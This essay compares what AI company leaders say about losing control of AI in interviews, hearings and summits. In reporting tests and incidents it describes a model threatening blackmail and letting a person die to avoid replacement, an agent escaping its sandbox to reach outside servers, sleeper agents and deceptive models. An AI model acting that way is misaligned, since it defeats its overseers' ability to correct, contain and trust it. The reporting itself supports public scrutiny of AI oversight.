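In July 2025, Amodei said on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology podcast that he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer". He traced his sense of urgency to his father's death in 2006 from an illness that became far more curable within a few years. He also said that AI's risks were "getting closer and closer", and called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, described the interview as candid. He was candid about his feelings, but these remarks score almost nothing on the four questions because he did not say what might go wrong with the AI itself, how likely it was or whether it could happen with Claude.

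That November, Fortune (2025) summarized his view of the risks as a sequence ending with loss of control. AI that helps people with dangerous science comes before the existential threat, in which AI becomes too autonomous and locks humans out of their own systems.

In an interview the following February, Patel asked Amodei what a stable world would look like if many people could soon build huge populations of AIs, some of them misaligned. Amodei first said that the few companies now at the frontier should all do proper alignment work and run classifiers that block help with biological weapons. He agreed that this would not solve the problem in the long run, and said that the world would need "some architecture of governance" for people, AIs and mixtures of the two. He then discussed bioterrorism and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

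Much of that answer is about misuse, but it wasn't exactly an evasion. A question about how a whole society can stay stable invites an answer about governance, and Amodei admitted what he couldn't solve. When Patel suggested that checks and balances might fail altogether, Amodei said governments might have to work together, then added, "I don't know." He gave no likelihood for any of it. He talked about China for much longer, but only because Patel had asked why China and the United States shouldn't both have powerful AI.

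Amodei was more specific about his own models. Late in a conversation of more than two hours, Patel asked why Anthropic gives Claude a set of values instead of having it simply serve each user. Amodei said that Claude should mostly follow instructions, within limits such as never making biological weapons. "We're actually pretty far on the corrigible side," he said, using the researchers' term for an AI that accepts human correction. This was a reassuring statement about keeping control of a particular product, though Patel had asked whose values the model should have.

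### Altman, Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg

In December 2024, a Fox News interviewer who admitted to having only a basic understanding of AI asked Altman twice about control. The first question was about AI becoming sentient, making its own decisions and telling humans they were no longer in charge. Altman said things did not seem to be heading that way, and that the right question would be how complex a task AI could do. When the interviewer then asked about AI taking over, Altman talked about people and companies having too much power. He did not say in either reply whether AI could escape control. In June 2015, while co-founding OpenAI, he had said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and joked that there would be great companies in the meantime.

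Pichai's 2023 answer on *60 Minutes* is unusual because the question was so open. Scott Pelley asked only what the downsides were, and Pichai named loss of control rather than, say, job losses or fake images. According to Lovely, CBS put most of the interview in a paywalled online segment, so relatively few people probably saw it. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" when asked about p(doom), a question that analysts on Alphabet's earnings calls have little reason to ask.

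In 2023, a CBS interviewer asked Nadella about "lights out for humanity" but said it felt "a little bit silly" even to contemplate it. Nadella took it seriously. He said the way to deal with runaway AI was to make sure it never runs away, and that companies should start with uses where humans "unambiguously, unquestionably are in charge". Four months later, WIRED asked him whether superintelligence would arrive, and he could easily turn to AI's benefits instead. He said he was haunted by how late the industrial revolution had come to the places where he grew up.

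Zuckerberg's denials are more specific than some other leaders' warnings. In 2016 he said machines would serve humans by default "unless we really mess something up". In April 2024 he told an interviewer that nothing Meta or anyone else was working on for the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. That claim covers his own models and a fixed period, so anyone could check it a year later, but it doesn't cover what he expected after that.

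### How much the leaders volunteered

The table applies the four questions to twelve exchanges from these interviews. "Partly" in the third column usually means the speaker described people losing control without saying the AI would act against their intentions.

| Speaker and occasion | What the interviewer asked about | AI acting against human intentions? | Likelihood? | Own models? | Unprompted? |
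| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, podcast, October 2023 | His p(doom) | Partly | 10–25% | No | No |
| Amodei, interview, November 2024 | His p(doom) | No | No | No | No |
| Amodei with Patel, February 2026 | Living with misaligned AIs | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Musk with Rogan, February 2025 | AI's help with engineering | Partly | 20% | No | Yes |
| Musk with Patel, February 2026 | Whether humans keep control | Partly | No | Yes | No |
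| Musk with Patel, on "politically correct" AI | Humans and AIs getting along | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Musk with The Economist, July 2026 | Human control in ten years | Partly | Control "unlikely" | No | No |
| Musk with The Economist, on the odds | Whether 10–20% still holds | No | "Not zero" | No | No |
| Altman, Fox News, December 2024 | AI taking over | No | No | No | No |
| Pichai, *60 Minutes*, April 2023 | Downsides of AI | Partly | No | No | Partly |
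| Pichai with Fridman, 2025 | His p(doom) | No | "Pretty high" | No | No |
| Nadella, CBS, February 2023 | "Lights out for humanity" | Yes | No | Partly | No |

None of the twelve appearances meets all four criteria. Eight contain a strong statement, meaning the speaker said AI could escape control or do terrible things, or rated the danger as substantial. Five of these statements were answers to a direct question, only two were fully volunteered, and Pichai's on *60 Minutes* falls in between.

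Both volunteered statements are Musk's, and both are about AI that developers have made politically correct. Musk sells Grok as the alternative to such AI. He told Rogan that he got into AI because he wanted a model that wouldn't rank misgendering above nuclear war, according to Deccan Herald. His warning therefore also promotes his product over his competitors', as the marketing explanation would predict, although he may well believe it. A volunteered remark also isn't necessarily spontaneous. In October 2026, Musk repeated the HAL story to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, and again used chimpanzees to explain why humans won't stay in charge, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of excerpts.

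Podcasts therefore bring out candor only some of the time. Leaders mostly make strong statements when a host asks for them, but in four of the nine exchanges with a direct question, the speaker declined to give a number, changed the subject or answered mainly about something else. That is too often to fit the theory that executives hold one view and reveal as much of it as they are asked for.

These counts probably make interviews look more candid than they are. Lovely searched for remarks about existential risk, and reporters write up the striking ones, so the table omits the many hours of interviews in which nobody mentioned the subject. The sample is also small, with only twelve exchanges, five of them Musk's.

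### How the interviewer changes the answer

Patel's interviews with Amodei show how much depends on the host's choice of topics. Going by the chapter list of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, their first interview, in 2023, spent more than 20 minutes on alignment and on misuse versus misalignment. The list for their 2026 conversation has no alignment chapter, but it has about 45 minutes on buying computing power and making a profit. Anthropic's annual revenue had grown from almost nothing to more than $9 billion in between, so questions about the business were natural. Chapter titles are a rough guide, since the discussion of Claude's values falls under a chapter about China. Still, a listener who noticed that Amodei talked less about alignment in 2026 could easily attribute the change to him, even though Patel had chosen most of the topics.

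Interviewers for a general audience are often blunter about catastrophe than technical hosts. CBS and Fox News interviewers asked the questions about "lights out for humanity" and about a tool that "decides to take over". *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, a 2026 episode of New York Times columnist Ross Douthat's podcast, includes a chapter with Amodei called "What if it goes rogue?". The chapter takes up less than 6 of the episode's 62 minutes, about half as long as the one on white-collar jobs.

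Technical hosts can ask follow-up questions that a television interviewer may not know to ask. When Musk said that AI should seek the truth, Patel knew about reward hacking, so he could explain why the answer was incomplete. He eventually got Musk to describe what xAI was doing about deception.

Adversarial questioning seems to help less. Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of exploding, but he still didn't give an estimate. When Kantrowitz confronted Amodei with his critics, Amodei got angry and talked about his family history. A *New Yorker* writer told Jensen Huang that a robot surely poses risks that a microwave oven does not, and Huang replied that he had never once worried about the technology. An executive who doesn't want to give odds can change the subject, because a host can't compel an answer and usually wants guests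 to come back.

Podcasts also have nobody present to represent the other side. On Kantrowitz's podcast, Amodei said it was an "outrageous lie" that he thought only he could build AI safely, a claim he attributed to Huang and others. Huang wasn't there, so the podcast gave listeners only Amodei's side. Lichtenberg printed a statement below Amodei's account in which an Nvidia spokesperson accused Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture."

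### Choosing hosts, and what reaches everyone else

Executives decide which interviews to accept, and Amodei seems to consider a long talk with a well-informed host franker than most of his public statements. He told Patel that he speaks to Anthropic's whole staff for an hour every two weeks and tries to be completely unfiltered. In public, he said, "defensive communication" is often necessary because the world is full of people who interpret things in bad faith. When Patel suggested that the interview could stand in for one of those staff talks, Amodei agreed that it was "a little like that".

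Companies can sometimes also control what gets published from these conversations. In May 2023 the start-up Humanloop published a summary of a conversation in which Altman said that existing models weren't dangerous and that regulating them would be a big mistake. Humanloop later replaced the summary with a notice that it had removed the content at OpenAI's request, though archived copies survive, according to Lovely. That same month, Altman was urging Congress to regulate AI. The two positions were compatible because he wanted rules only for future models, but the summary made that limit much clearer.

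Most people see only a clip, headline or summary of an interview, and these often differ from what the leader said. The Economist posted a ten-minute video of its interview with Musk under a title saying that humans will no longer be in control in ten years, although he had said only that continued control was unlikely. A summary published with the transcript says that he "maintained" the 10 to 20% estimate, though he had twice avoided doing so. The headline of 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, says that Musk compared AI to a rocket with a 20% chance of exploding, but both the comparison and the number came from Minton Beddoes.

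News stories often leave out loss of control. Musk told Patel flatly that humans won't control much smarter AI, but *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’* (Ma, 2026) led with the national debt. Fortune's report on Amodei's conversation with Patel led with the danger of overspending on data centers (Fortune, 2026). Its story on the Economist interview led with Musk's proposal that rival companies review each other's models. These are reasonable choices for a business magazine, but they leave its readers with little idea of what the two men said about control.

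Musk's return to Rogan's show in October 2025 drew nearly 2 million views within a day. Smart (2025), in *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI*, covered the interview as a culture-war story for a sports site. The OECD's *Elon Musk Warns of Rapid AI-Driven Job Displacement* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, describes it as a warning about desk jobs.

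## What leaders say to legislators and under oath

Legislative committees have more leverage than podcast hosts, who can only repeat a question that goes unanswered. A committee can put a witness under oath, seat critics at the same table, demand written answers afterwards and issue subpoenas. Legislators use these powers unevenly, though, and spend much of their time on jobs, elections, chips and China. When they do ask about losing control of AI, executives give them fewer probabilities than they give interviewers, but tell them more about their companies' own models.

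### Altman before the Senate in May 2023

On May 16, 2023, Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that was starting to consider rules for AI. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience known for criticizing current AI. All three testified under oath, and each senator had seven minutes for questions, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

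Altman's prepared remarks were mostly upbeat. Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, introduces OpenAI with its founding belief that safe AI "offers tremendous possibilities for humanity". When he delivered the equivalent sentence aloud, he added that AI "creates serious risks we have to work together to manage". He suggested licensing and testing the most capable models, but his spoken statement did not describe any catastrophe they might cause.

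Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked the first questions. He had said in his opening remarks that job losses were perhaps his biggest nightmare. He read out Altman's 2015 sentence about superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence and said Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Then he asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was, and whether Altman shared his concern.

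Altman talked about jobs for about 300 words. He expected AI to eliminate some and create better ones, and said he was very optimistic. He also called GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model, "a tool, not a creature", and said people had "a great deal of control" over how they used it. He did not correct the senator's reading of his 2015 sentence or name a nightmare.

Montgomery answered next and talked about retraining workers. Marcus also discussed jobs, then said he wasn't sure he was allowed to bring this up, but Altman's worst fear was probably not employment. Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is", he said, and the senators ought to find out.

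When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman repeated that he was optimistic about work, then said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Neither Blumenthal nor the next questioner, Senator Josh Hawley, asked what the harm would be. Blumenthal thanked Altman, and Hawley asked about elections.

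Altman named a worst fear only after a quotation, a direct question and a prompt from another witness, and his answer was still vague. He did not say that AI might act against anyone's intentions, and he gave no likelihood. Blumenthal is partly to blame, because he offered a harmless interpretation of an alarming sentence and then asked two questions at once, which let Altman answer the easier one. But Altman knew the sentence wasn't about jobs, because he had written it.

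Altman was more specific when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to name two or three reforms. Kennedy told them to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, deliberately or not, use AI to "kill all of us". Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits. As an example of a test, he suggested checking whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from the developer's computers.

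Kennedy asked about reckless people, and Altman answered by talking about an AI that escapes. He did the reverse on Fox News the following year. Asking witnesses to propose rules may work better than asking what they fear, because a witness who proposes a safety test has to say what it tests for.

### Amodei's three time horizons

Ten weeks later, Amodei testified to the same subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), he sorted the risks by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, privacy and misinformation, were already present or about to be. In two to three years, the medium term, people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biological weapons. He put loss of control in the long term. As AI systems gained autonomy, he wrote, "we may face increasing challenges in controlling them", and at the extreme a powerful AI could threaten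 all of humanity.

He gave no date or probability for that outcome. He wrote that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real". That same month he told an interviewer there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk of things going wrong. This is one of the few cases where the same person addressed two audiences within weeks, and he was more cautious in the written testimony.

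However, Amodei explained his emphasis to the senators. He wrote that long-term risks were too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle easily, and that it might be best to start with more imminent ones as practice. He was open about adapting his message to what Congress could act on. Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* that Amodei had already sorted risks into the same three periods at a Fortune conference two weeks before the hearing.

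The press coverage of the two events differed more than the framework did. Fortune's headline was about the long-term risk that AI might become too independent. Bloomberg News' headline, *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023), was about the medium-term risk, which Amodei had told the senators was the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". According to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, he listed the risks for all three periods in his spoken opening, with the long-term ones last.

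Amodei's most striking statement is on the fifth of the six pages of his testimony to Congress, in a sub-point about testing. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, and suggested that the tests could measure an AI's ability to "escape control". He then wrote that AI was hard to control "even where safety is prioritized", so strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which "may be a necessary outcome". Like Altman's remark about escaping models, this came up in a discussion of rules.

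### Jack Clark and the blackmail test

In June 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified for the company before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) describes two kinds of risk: people misusing AI, and AI systems taking actions "which are not intended by their creators".

He illustrated the second with a test of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers told Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark wrote that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this behavior in the real world.

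Clark described his own company's AI acting against its developers' intentions, and did so unprompted. The only thing missing is a likelihood, so his account does better on the four questions than any interview answer from Altman, Amodei, Musk or the other chief executives. It is also concrete enough for other researchers to check, unlike a p(doom).

The blackmail example also supported a policy Anthropic had long favored, stronger controls on selling advanced chips to China, which was Clark's first recommendation. He put the blackmail under the mild heading "Accident Risks" and concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". He gave little evidence that American companies could manage the problem. An addendum to the same testimony cites Anthropic's 2024 research on "sleeper agents", AI systems that behave normally until something triggers them, as a sign that some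 risks are difficult to test for.

According to the transcript in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Clark read his statement aloud almost word for word. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had opened with a clip from *The Matrix*, which he described as humans fighting an AI army that had escaped their control. He then asked Clark about a test that Anthropic had published the week before and that Clark's statement had left out. In the test, an AI named Alex learned that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it, and got the chance to let him die. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to confirm that Alex had chosen to save itself and "essentially, kill the human".

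Clark said that Anthropic puts its models in extreme scenarios and that they sometimes take actions the company needs to study and publish research on. Krishnamoorthi replied, "So the answer is yes," and Clark said, "Correct." Krishnamoorthi already knew the result and needed only a yes or no, whereas a podcast host might have let the first reply pass.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, described the blackmail test, said it disturbed him that his computer could turn on him, and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark told him he shouldn't be, because American AI companies do this safety research and publish it. Clark said the severe risks could come from Chinese models, because nobody would know if they behaved the same way.

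This is a weak reason not to worry, because publishing a test tells people that a model can resort to blackmail but doesn't stop the model from doing so. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could act normally for six months before changing its behavior. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that a developer could build such a sleeper agent, that detecting one was "very hard", and that checking a single model would take one of Anthropic's teams a month. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." The difficulty Clark described isn't specific to Chinese models.

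Another member, named Johnson in the transcript, asked whether making AI safe would slow the United States down. Clark said Anthropic saw no tradeoff so far, and compared AI to cars, which people buy partly because they have airbags and seat belts. Two years earlier, Amodei had told senators that proper safety standards might force a substantial slowdown. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since Clark was describing the present and Amodei was talking about possible future standards. But Clark was addressing a committee that wanted to beat China, and he presented safety as something that would help American companies sell more.

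Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, gave the committee its bluntest warning that day that humans might lose control of very advanced AI. He urged Congress to set up a classified program to measure that risk. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a description of the hearing as Congress's most serious discussion of human-level AI to date. Clark was therefore facing unusually well-prepared questioners.

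### Quoting leaders back to themselves

Several of these questions began with something the witness or their company had said elsewhere. Blumenthal used Altman's 2015 writing. Senator Richard Durbin reminded Altman that he had told the podcast host Kara Swisher that AI developers shouldn't get the legal immunity that social media companies have. Dunn quoted from Clark's newsletter. Krishnamoorthi cited a private meeting in which Clark had described feeding Claude his diary entries and asking it what he was leaving out.

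Quoting published material back to executives makes it harder for them to tell each audience something different, but quoting a test result works better than quoting an opinion. Altman could leave the meaning of a sentence from 2015 unclear, especially after Blumenthal had suggested a harmless interpretation. Clark could hardly deny what Anthropic had just published about its own experiment.

### Altman's private meetings in 2026

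Altman's proposals to Congress changed a lot between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 he wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. In May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. According to people familiar with his message, cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), he urged Congress in June 2026 to reject mandatory approval before release and instead fund testing at the Commerce Department. He also wanted the department to hire scientists who understood cybersecurity and biological weapons.

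The audience was Congress each time, so the audience alone can't explain the change. But the politics had shifted. In 2023 Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Days before Altman's 2026 visit, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for government testing, for up to 30 days before release. By then OpenAI was also a much larger business, with more to lose from a delay.

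Altman never wanted licenses for the models of 2023. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that they were for a later stage, as the industry approached artificial general intelligence. That makes his later position harder to understand, because OpenAI's models were much closer to that stage in 2026 than when he asked for licenses.

Altman returned to Washington in late July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed a serious failure of control. During an internal security test, an AI agent built on GPT-5.6 had found a previously unknown software flaw, broken out of its isolated test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, reported that Senator Mark Warner planned to host Altman and Nvidia's Huang that week. Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda.

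Altman met the lawmakers behind closed doors, but reporters also questioned him. One asked, "Could there be other systems that were hacked by OpenAI?" Altman answered, "I mean there could be, yeah", according to Kanchwala's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. When a reporter asked whether the company was looking into those systems, he said "Thank you" and moved on. He also said he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" for what he was discussing with the Trump administration, but that companies needed to "pace" AI as it became more capable.

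His short answer about hacked systems was a more specific admission than anything he told Blumenthal in 2023, because it concerned OpenAI's own systems and a failure that had already happened. But the reporters could not make him answer the follow-up question, which was arguably more important. A committee could have demanded a reply, in writing if necessary. Altman may have answered it fully in his meetings with lawmakers, but the public has no transcript of those. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, policymakers can sometimes believe a company only in private talks, and then everyone else learns nothing.

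Senators also heard public testimony about the incident from Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI and now runs a small research nonprofit. In his five-minute statement on September 30, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said that about a thousand AIs had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face and had known it was outside their assigned tasks. He also said that there had been several such incidents, and that OpenAI had let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate only one and gave it six days on site. He had left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly and partly to "speak more freely about the industry".

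### The New York City Council hearing

Five days later, Kokotajlo testified again, this time to all 51 members of the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Two other former researchers also testified. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the month before, and Alex Turner had left Google DeepMind in June after Google signed a Pentagon contract he opposed. Coxon testified voluntarily, but the council had subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, which it rarely does, according to Gioino (2026) in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*.

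Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. He said AI now writes most of the code at these companies, and that people no longer check it very carefully. Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Gioino's report of his testimony is mostly about the Pentagon contract. Turner had sent 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive and now its chair. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, and Google signed the contract before the two had finished evaluating the proposals.

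Kokotajlo said that companies were already bad at noticing misaligned AI and were getting worse at it. As he had in the Senate, he warned that they might think they had solved the problem when they had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

The council also heard from current employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied "I don't know" and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was "remotely acceptable". Dwyer said companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that humans would keep control of them.

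Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and that OpenAI's commitment to safety did. According to Gioino's summary, the other three companies' representatives couldn't say how large the risk was either. Logan Graham of Anthropic said at the hearing that "getting this wrong has real consequences" and that the company welcomed "smart regulation".

Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged. Dwyer said human control was at stake and set a standard for training new models, which is more than Altman offered when Blumenthal asked about his worst fear. But the claim that the percentage doesn't matter is hard to defend. If even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, a company must estimate the chance before deciding whether to train a model. Dwyer could have said that OpenAI believed its current models were below that level, or that it didn't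 know whether they were.

The former researchers were far more specific than the company staff, partly because they were freer to speak. But people who think AI is likely to end in disaster are also more likely to quit an AI company and volunteer to testify about it, and many of the researchers who stayed may put the risk much lower. So the contrast between the two panels doesn't show that the companies' staff privately agreed with Coxon.

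### Time limits, subpoenas and deputies

The table applies the four questions to seven statements that company representatives made to legislators. "Partly" in the third column means the speaker mentioned AI escaping or people losing control but did not describe an AI acting against its developers' intentions.

| Speaker and occasion | What prompted it | AI acting against human intentions? | Likelihood? | Own models? | Unprompted? |
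| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman to Blumenthal, May 2023 | His biggest nightmare | No | No | Partly | No |
| Altman to Kennedy, May 2023 | Rules he would write | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Amodei, written testimony, July 2023 | His own choice | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Clark, written testimony, June 2025 | His own choice | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clark to Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 | The test with Alex and Kyle | Yes | No | Yes | No |
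| Clark to Dunn, June 2025 | Whether to worry | Partly | No | No | No |
| Dwyer to Menin, October 2026 | The size of the risk | Partly | No | Partly | No |

None of the seven statements gives a likelihood, while five of the twelve interview exchanges give at least a rough one. Six of the seven statements apply at least partly to the speaker's own models, compared with three of the twelve interview exchanges. The questions explain much of this, since Menin was the only legislator in the table who asked for a number. Legislators' staff prefer published test results, which are usually about a particular company's models. The sample is small, and three of the seven statements are Clark's. It also leaves out Musk's reported "above zero" remark to senators in 2023, because that meeting was closed.

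Time limits affect answers to questions more than they affect prepared statements. Kokotajlo needed only five minutes to describe a rogue AI swarm, give a 50% chance that AI would automate AI research by the end of 2028, and make two recommendations. But during questioning, a long answer leaves less time for a follow-up, and the next member usually changes the subject. When Senator Christopher Coons asked Altman whether developers should give models a set of values, Altman began by explaining why OpenAI releases its products at all. Coons had to interrupt him twice to get an answer.

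Short, narrow questions can get around this. With about a minute left, Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman said "we shouldn't allow that". Graham asked whether it could be done, and Altman said "Sure". Krishnamoorthi's exchange with Clark was similar. But such questions can only confirm what the legislator already suspects. A witness who knows about an unpublished danger can answer them all truthfully without mentioning it.

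A legislator who runs out of time can ask for a written answer, which a company has time to polish and the legislator can't interrupt. At the House hearing, Seth Moulton wanted to know how countries could agree on limits for the most dangerous uses of AI, but his time ran out before Clark could speak, so he asked Clark to reply for the record. Clark's reply came eleven weeks later in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025). The written question was about rules for military AI, and Clark's answer began by saying that Anthropic was "committed to building responsible and safe AI systems".

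An oath doesn't seem to make witnesses more specific, which may be because the law punishes false statements and vague ones are seldom false. Altman was under oath when he gave Blumenthal his vague answer. At the House hearing, Clark gave a much more detailed account of his company's AI misbehaving, and the transcript doesn't record anyone swearing him in.

Subpoenas had little visible effect on the testimony in New York. Kokotajlo had told senators much the same thing five days earlier, and Coxon, who came voluntarily, gave the starkest warning of the three. Subpoenas can force people to attend, and may help a former employee who wants to talk but has signed a confidentiality agreement. They would probably matter more for a chief executive who preferred not to appear.

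Companies can also send someone other than the chief executive, which helps both legislators and the company. Clark knew the details of Anthropic's tests and could tell Dunn how long it takes to look for a sleeper agent. But p(doom) is a personal estimate, and a deputy who gives one risks turning it into the company's official position. Amodei reaffirmed his estimate of 10 to 25% in June 2026. Anthropic's representative could have quoted it to the New York council four months later, but he gave no figure.

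Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and OpenAI was preparing to, so lawyers at both companies had reason to discourage anyone from giving a new figure outside a prospectus. That can't be the whole explanation, because Google and Meta had been public for years and their representatives didn't give a figure either.

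## What leaders say at summits and product launches

Executives attend summits as guests of the host government. They choose their topic, read a speech their staff helped write, thank the president or prime minister, and often leave without taking questions. Companies have even more control at a product launch, because they also invite the audience. Neither setting seems likely to produce much talk about losing control of AI, but summits are useful for comparison because the same few leaders return while the hosts' priorities change.

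Britain called the first of these meetings, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Later hosts dropped "safety" from the name. France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Pichai hardly mentioned loss of control in Paris and Delhi, as we would expect if leaders tell their hosts what they want to hear, but Amodei gave it more attention.

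### Paris, February 2025

At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron advertised France's electricity supply with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug". When he described a European model for AI, he talked about intellectual property, creativity and protecting children, but not safety, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-chair, said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans hold the key to their own future, in remarks posted by his office (PMO India, 2025). US Vice President JD Vance asked for a "deregulatory flavor".

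Pichai's speech suited this audience. In the prepared text, *The AI Action Summit*, Pichai (2025) called AI "a once in a lifetime technology" and said that every generation worries that new technology will make life worse for the next, but "it's almost always the opposite". He also mentioned some risks, which Business Today's *Sundar Pichai* (2025) lists as accuracy, misuse such as deepfakes, and effects on society. Two years earlier, when *60 Minutes* asked him an open question about the downsides of AI, he had named humanity losing control.

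Altman also talked about opportunity. Asked on stage for advice to people joining the AI race, he praised Vance for stressing the scale of the economic opportunity, Fox News (2025) reported. He told a reporter that the summit had "very different energy" from the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI executives said that in private meetings, government leaders cared more about getting data centers built than about safety, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). That may be true, but OpenAI had already chosen its subject three days before the opening, when it wrote that it looked forward to discussing how AI could "drive economic growth" (OpenAI, 2025).

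In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei thanked the French government and then called the summit a "missed opportunity". He listed three topics for the next one: keeping democracies ahead, the security risks of AI, and economic disruption. He put loss of control under security, after misuse. He cited a report by nearly 100 experts on "loss of control" scenarios, and said Anthropic's own research had shown that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals if developers don't train them very carefully.

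Amodei raised the danger even though neither the host nor any interviewer had asked about it. But he put it in the middle of his list, and he began with democracies' lead over authoritarian countries, the topic most likely to appeal to the American delegation.

### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

In January 2026, Minton Beddoes of The Economist chaired a session with Amodei and Hassabis at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. She had heard that Amodei was writing an essay about risk and asked for a preview. He described a scene from the film *Contact*, in which a candidate to meet aliens says she would ask them how they survived their "technological adolescence". He then listed what humanity had to deal with in the next few years, starting with how to keep control of highly autonomous systems that are smarter than any human. After that he listed misuse by individuals, misuse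 by states, economic effects and whatever nobody had thought of.

Minton Beddoes picked jobs from the list, then moved on to the public backlash, China and chip exports. She asked about "all-powerful malign AI" only near the end, pointing out that models had proved capable of deception over the past year. Amodei replied that Anthropic had worried about this from the beginning and had "increasingly documented the bad behaviours of the models". He was skeptical of people who thought disaster was the most likely outcome. But he said "there is risk of something going wrong" if companies built AI poorly and raced with no guardrails. He gave no percentage, although he had said 25% at an Axios event four months earlier.

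Hassabis was asked more broadly whether the past year had made him more confident or more worried. He talked first about bad actors, then said that making AI technically safe was "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space", and that competing projects might not have either. Earlier, he had said the speakers should discuss the risks of AI that improves itself without a human involved, but nobody did so until much later.

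Amodei and Hassabis both said they would prefer slower progress. "Well, you could just slow down," Minton Beddoes told Amodei. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the question would be one for him and Hassabis to work out. This was the sharpest challenge of the session, and a keynote speaker would not have faced it. But the audience had time for only one question, about why humanity has found no aliens, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

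### The essay Amodei published the following week

Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* runs to about 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026). It appeared within about a week of his Davos preview and has the same subject and opening scene, so comparing the two is a good way to see what changes when a leader has no host and no time limit.

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He writes that this "country of geniuses" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, so the important question is whether AI would make that choice.

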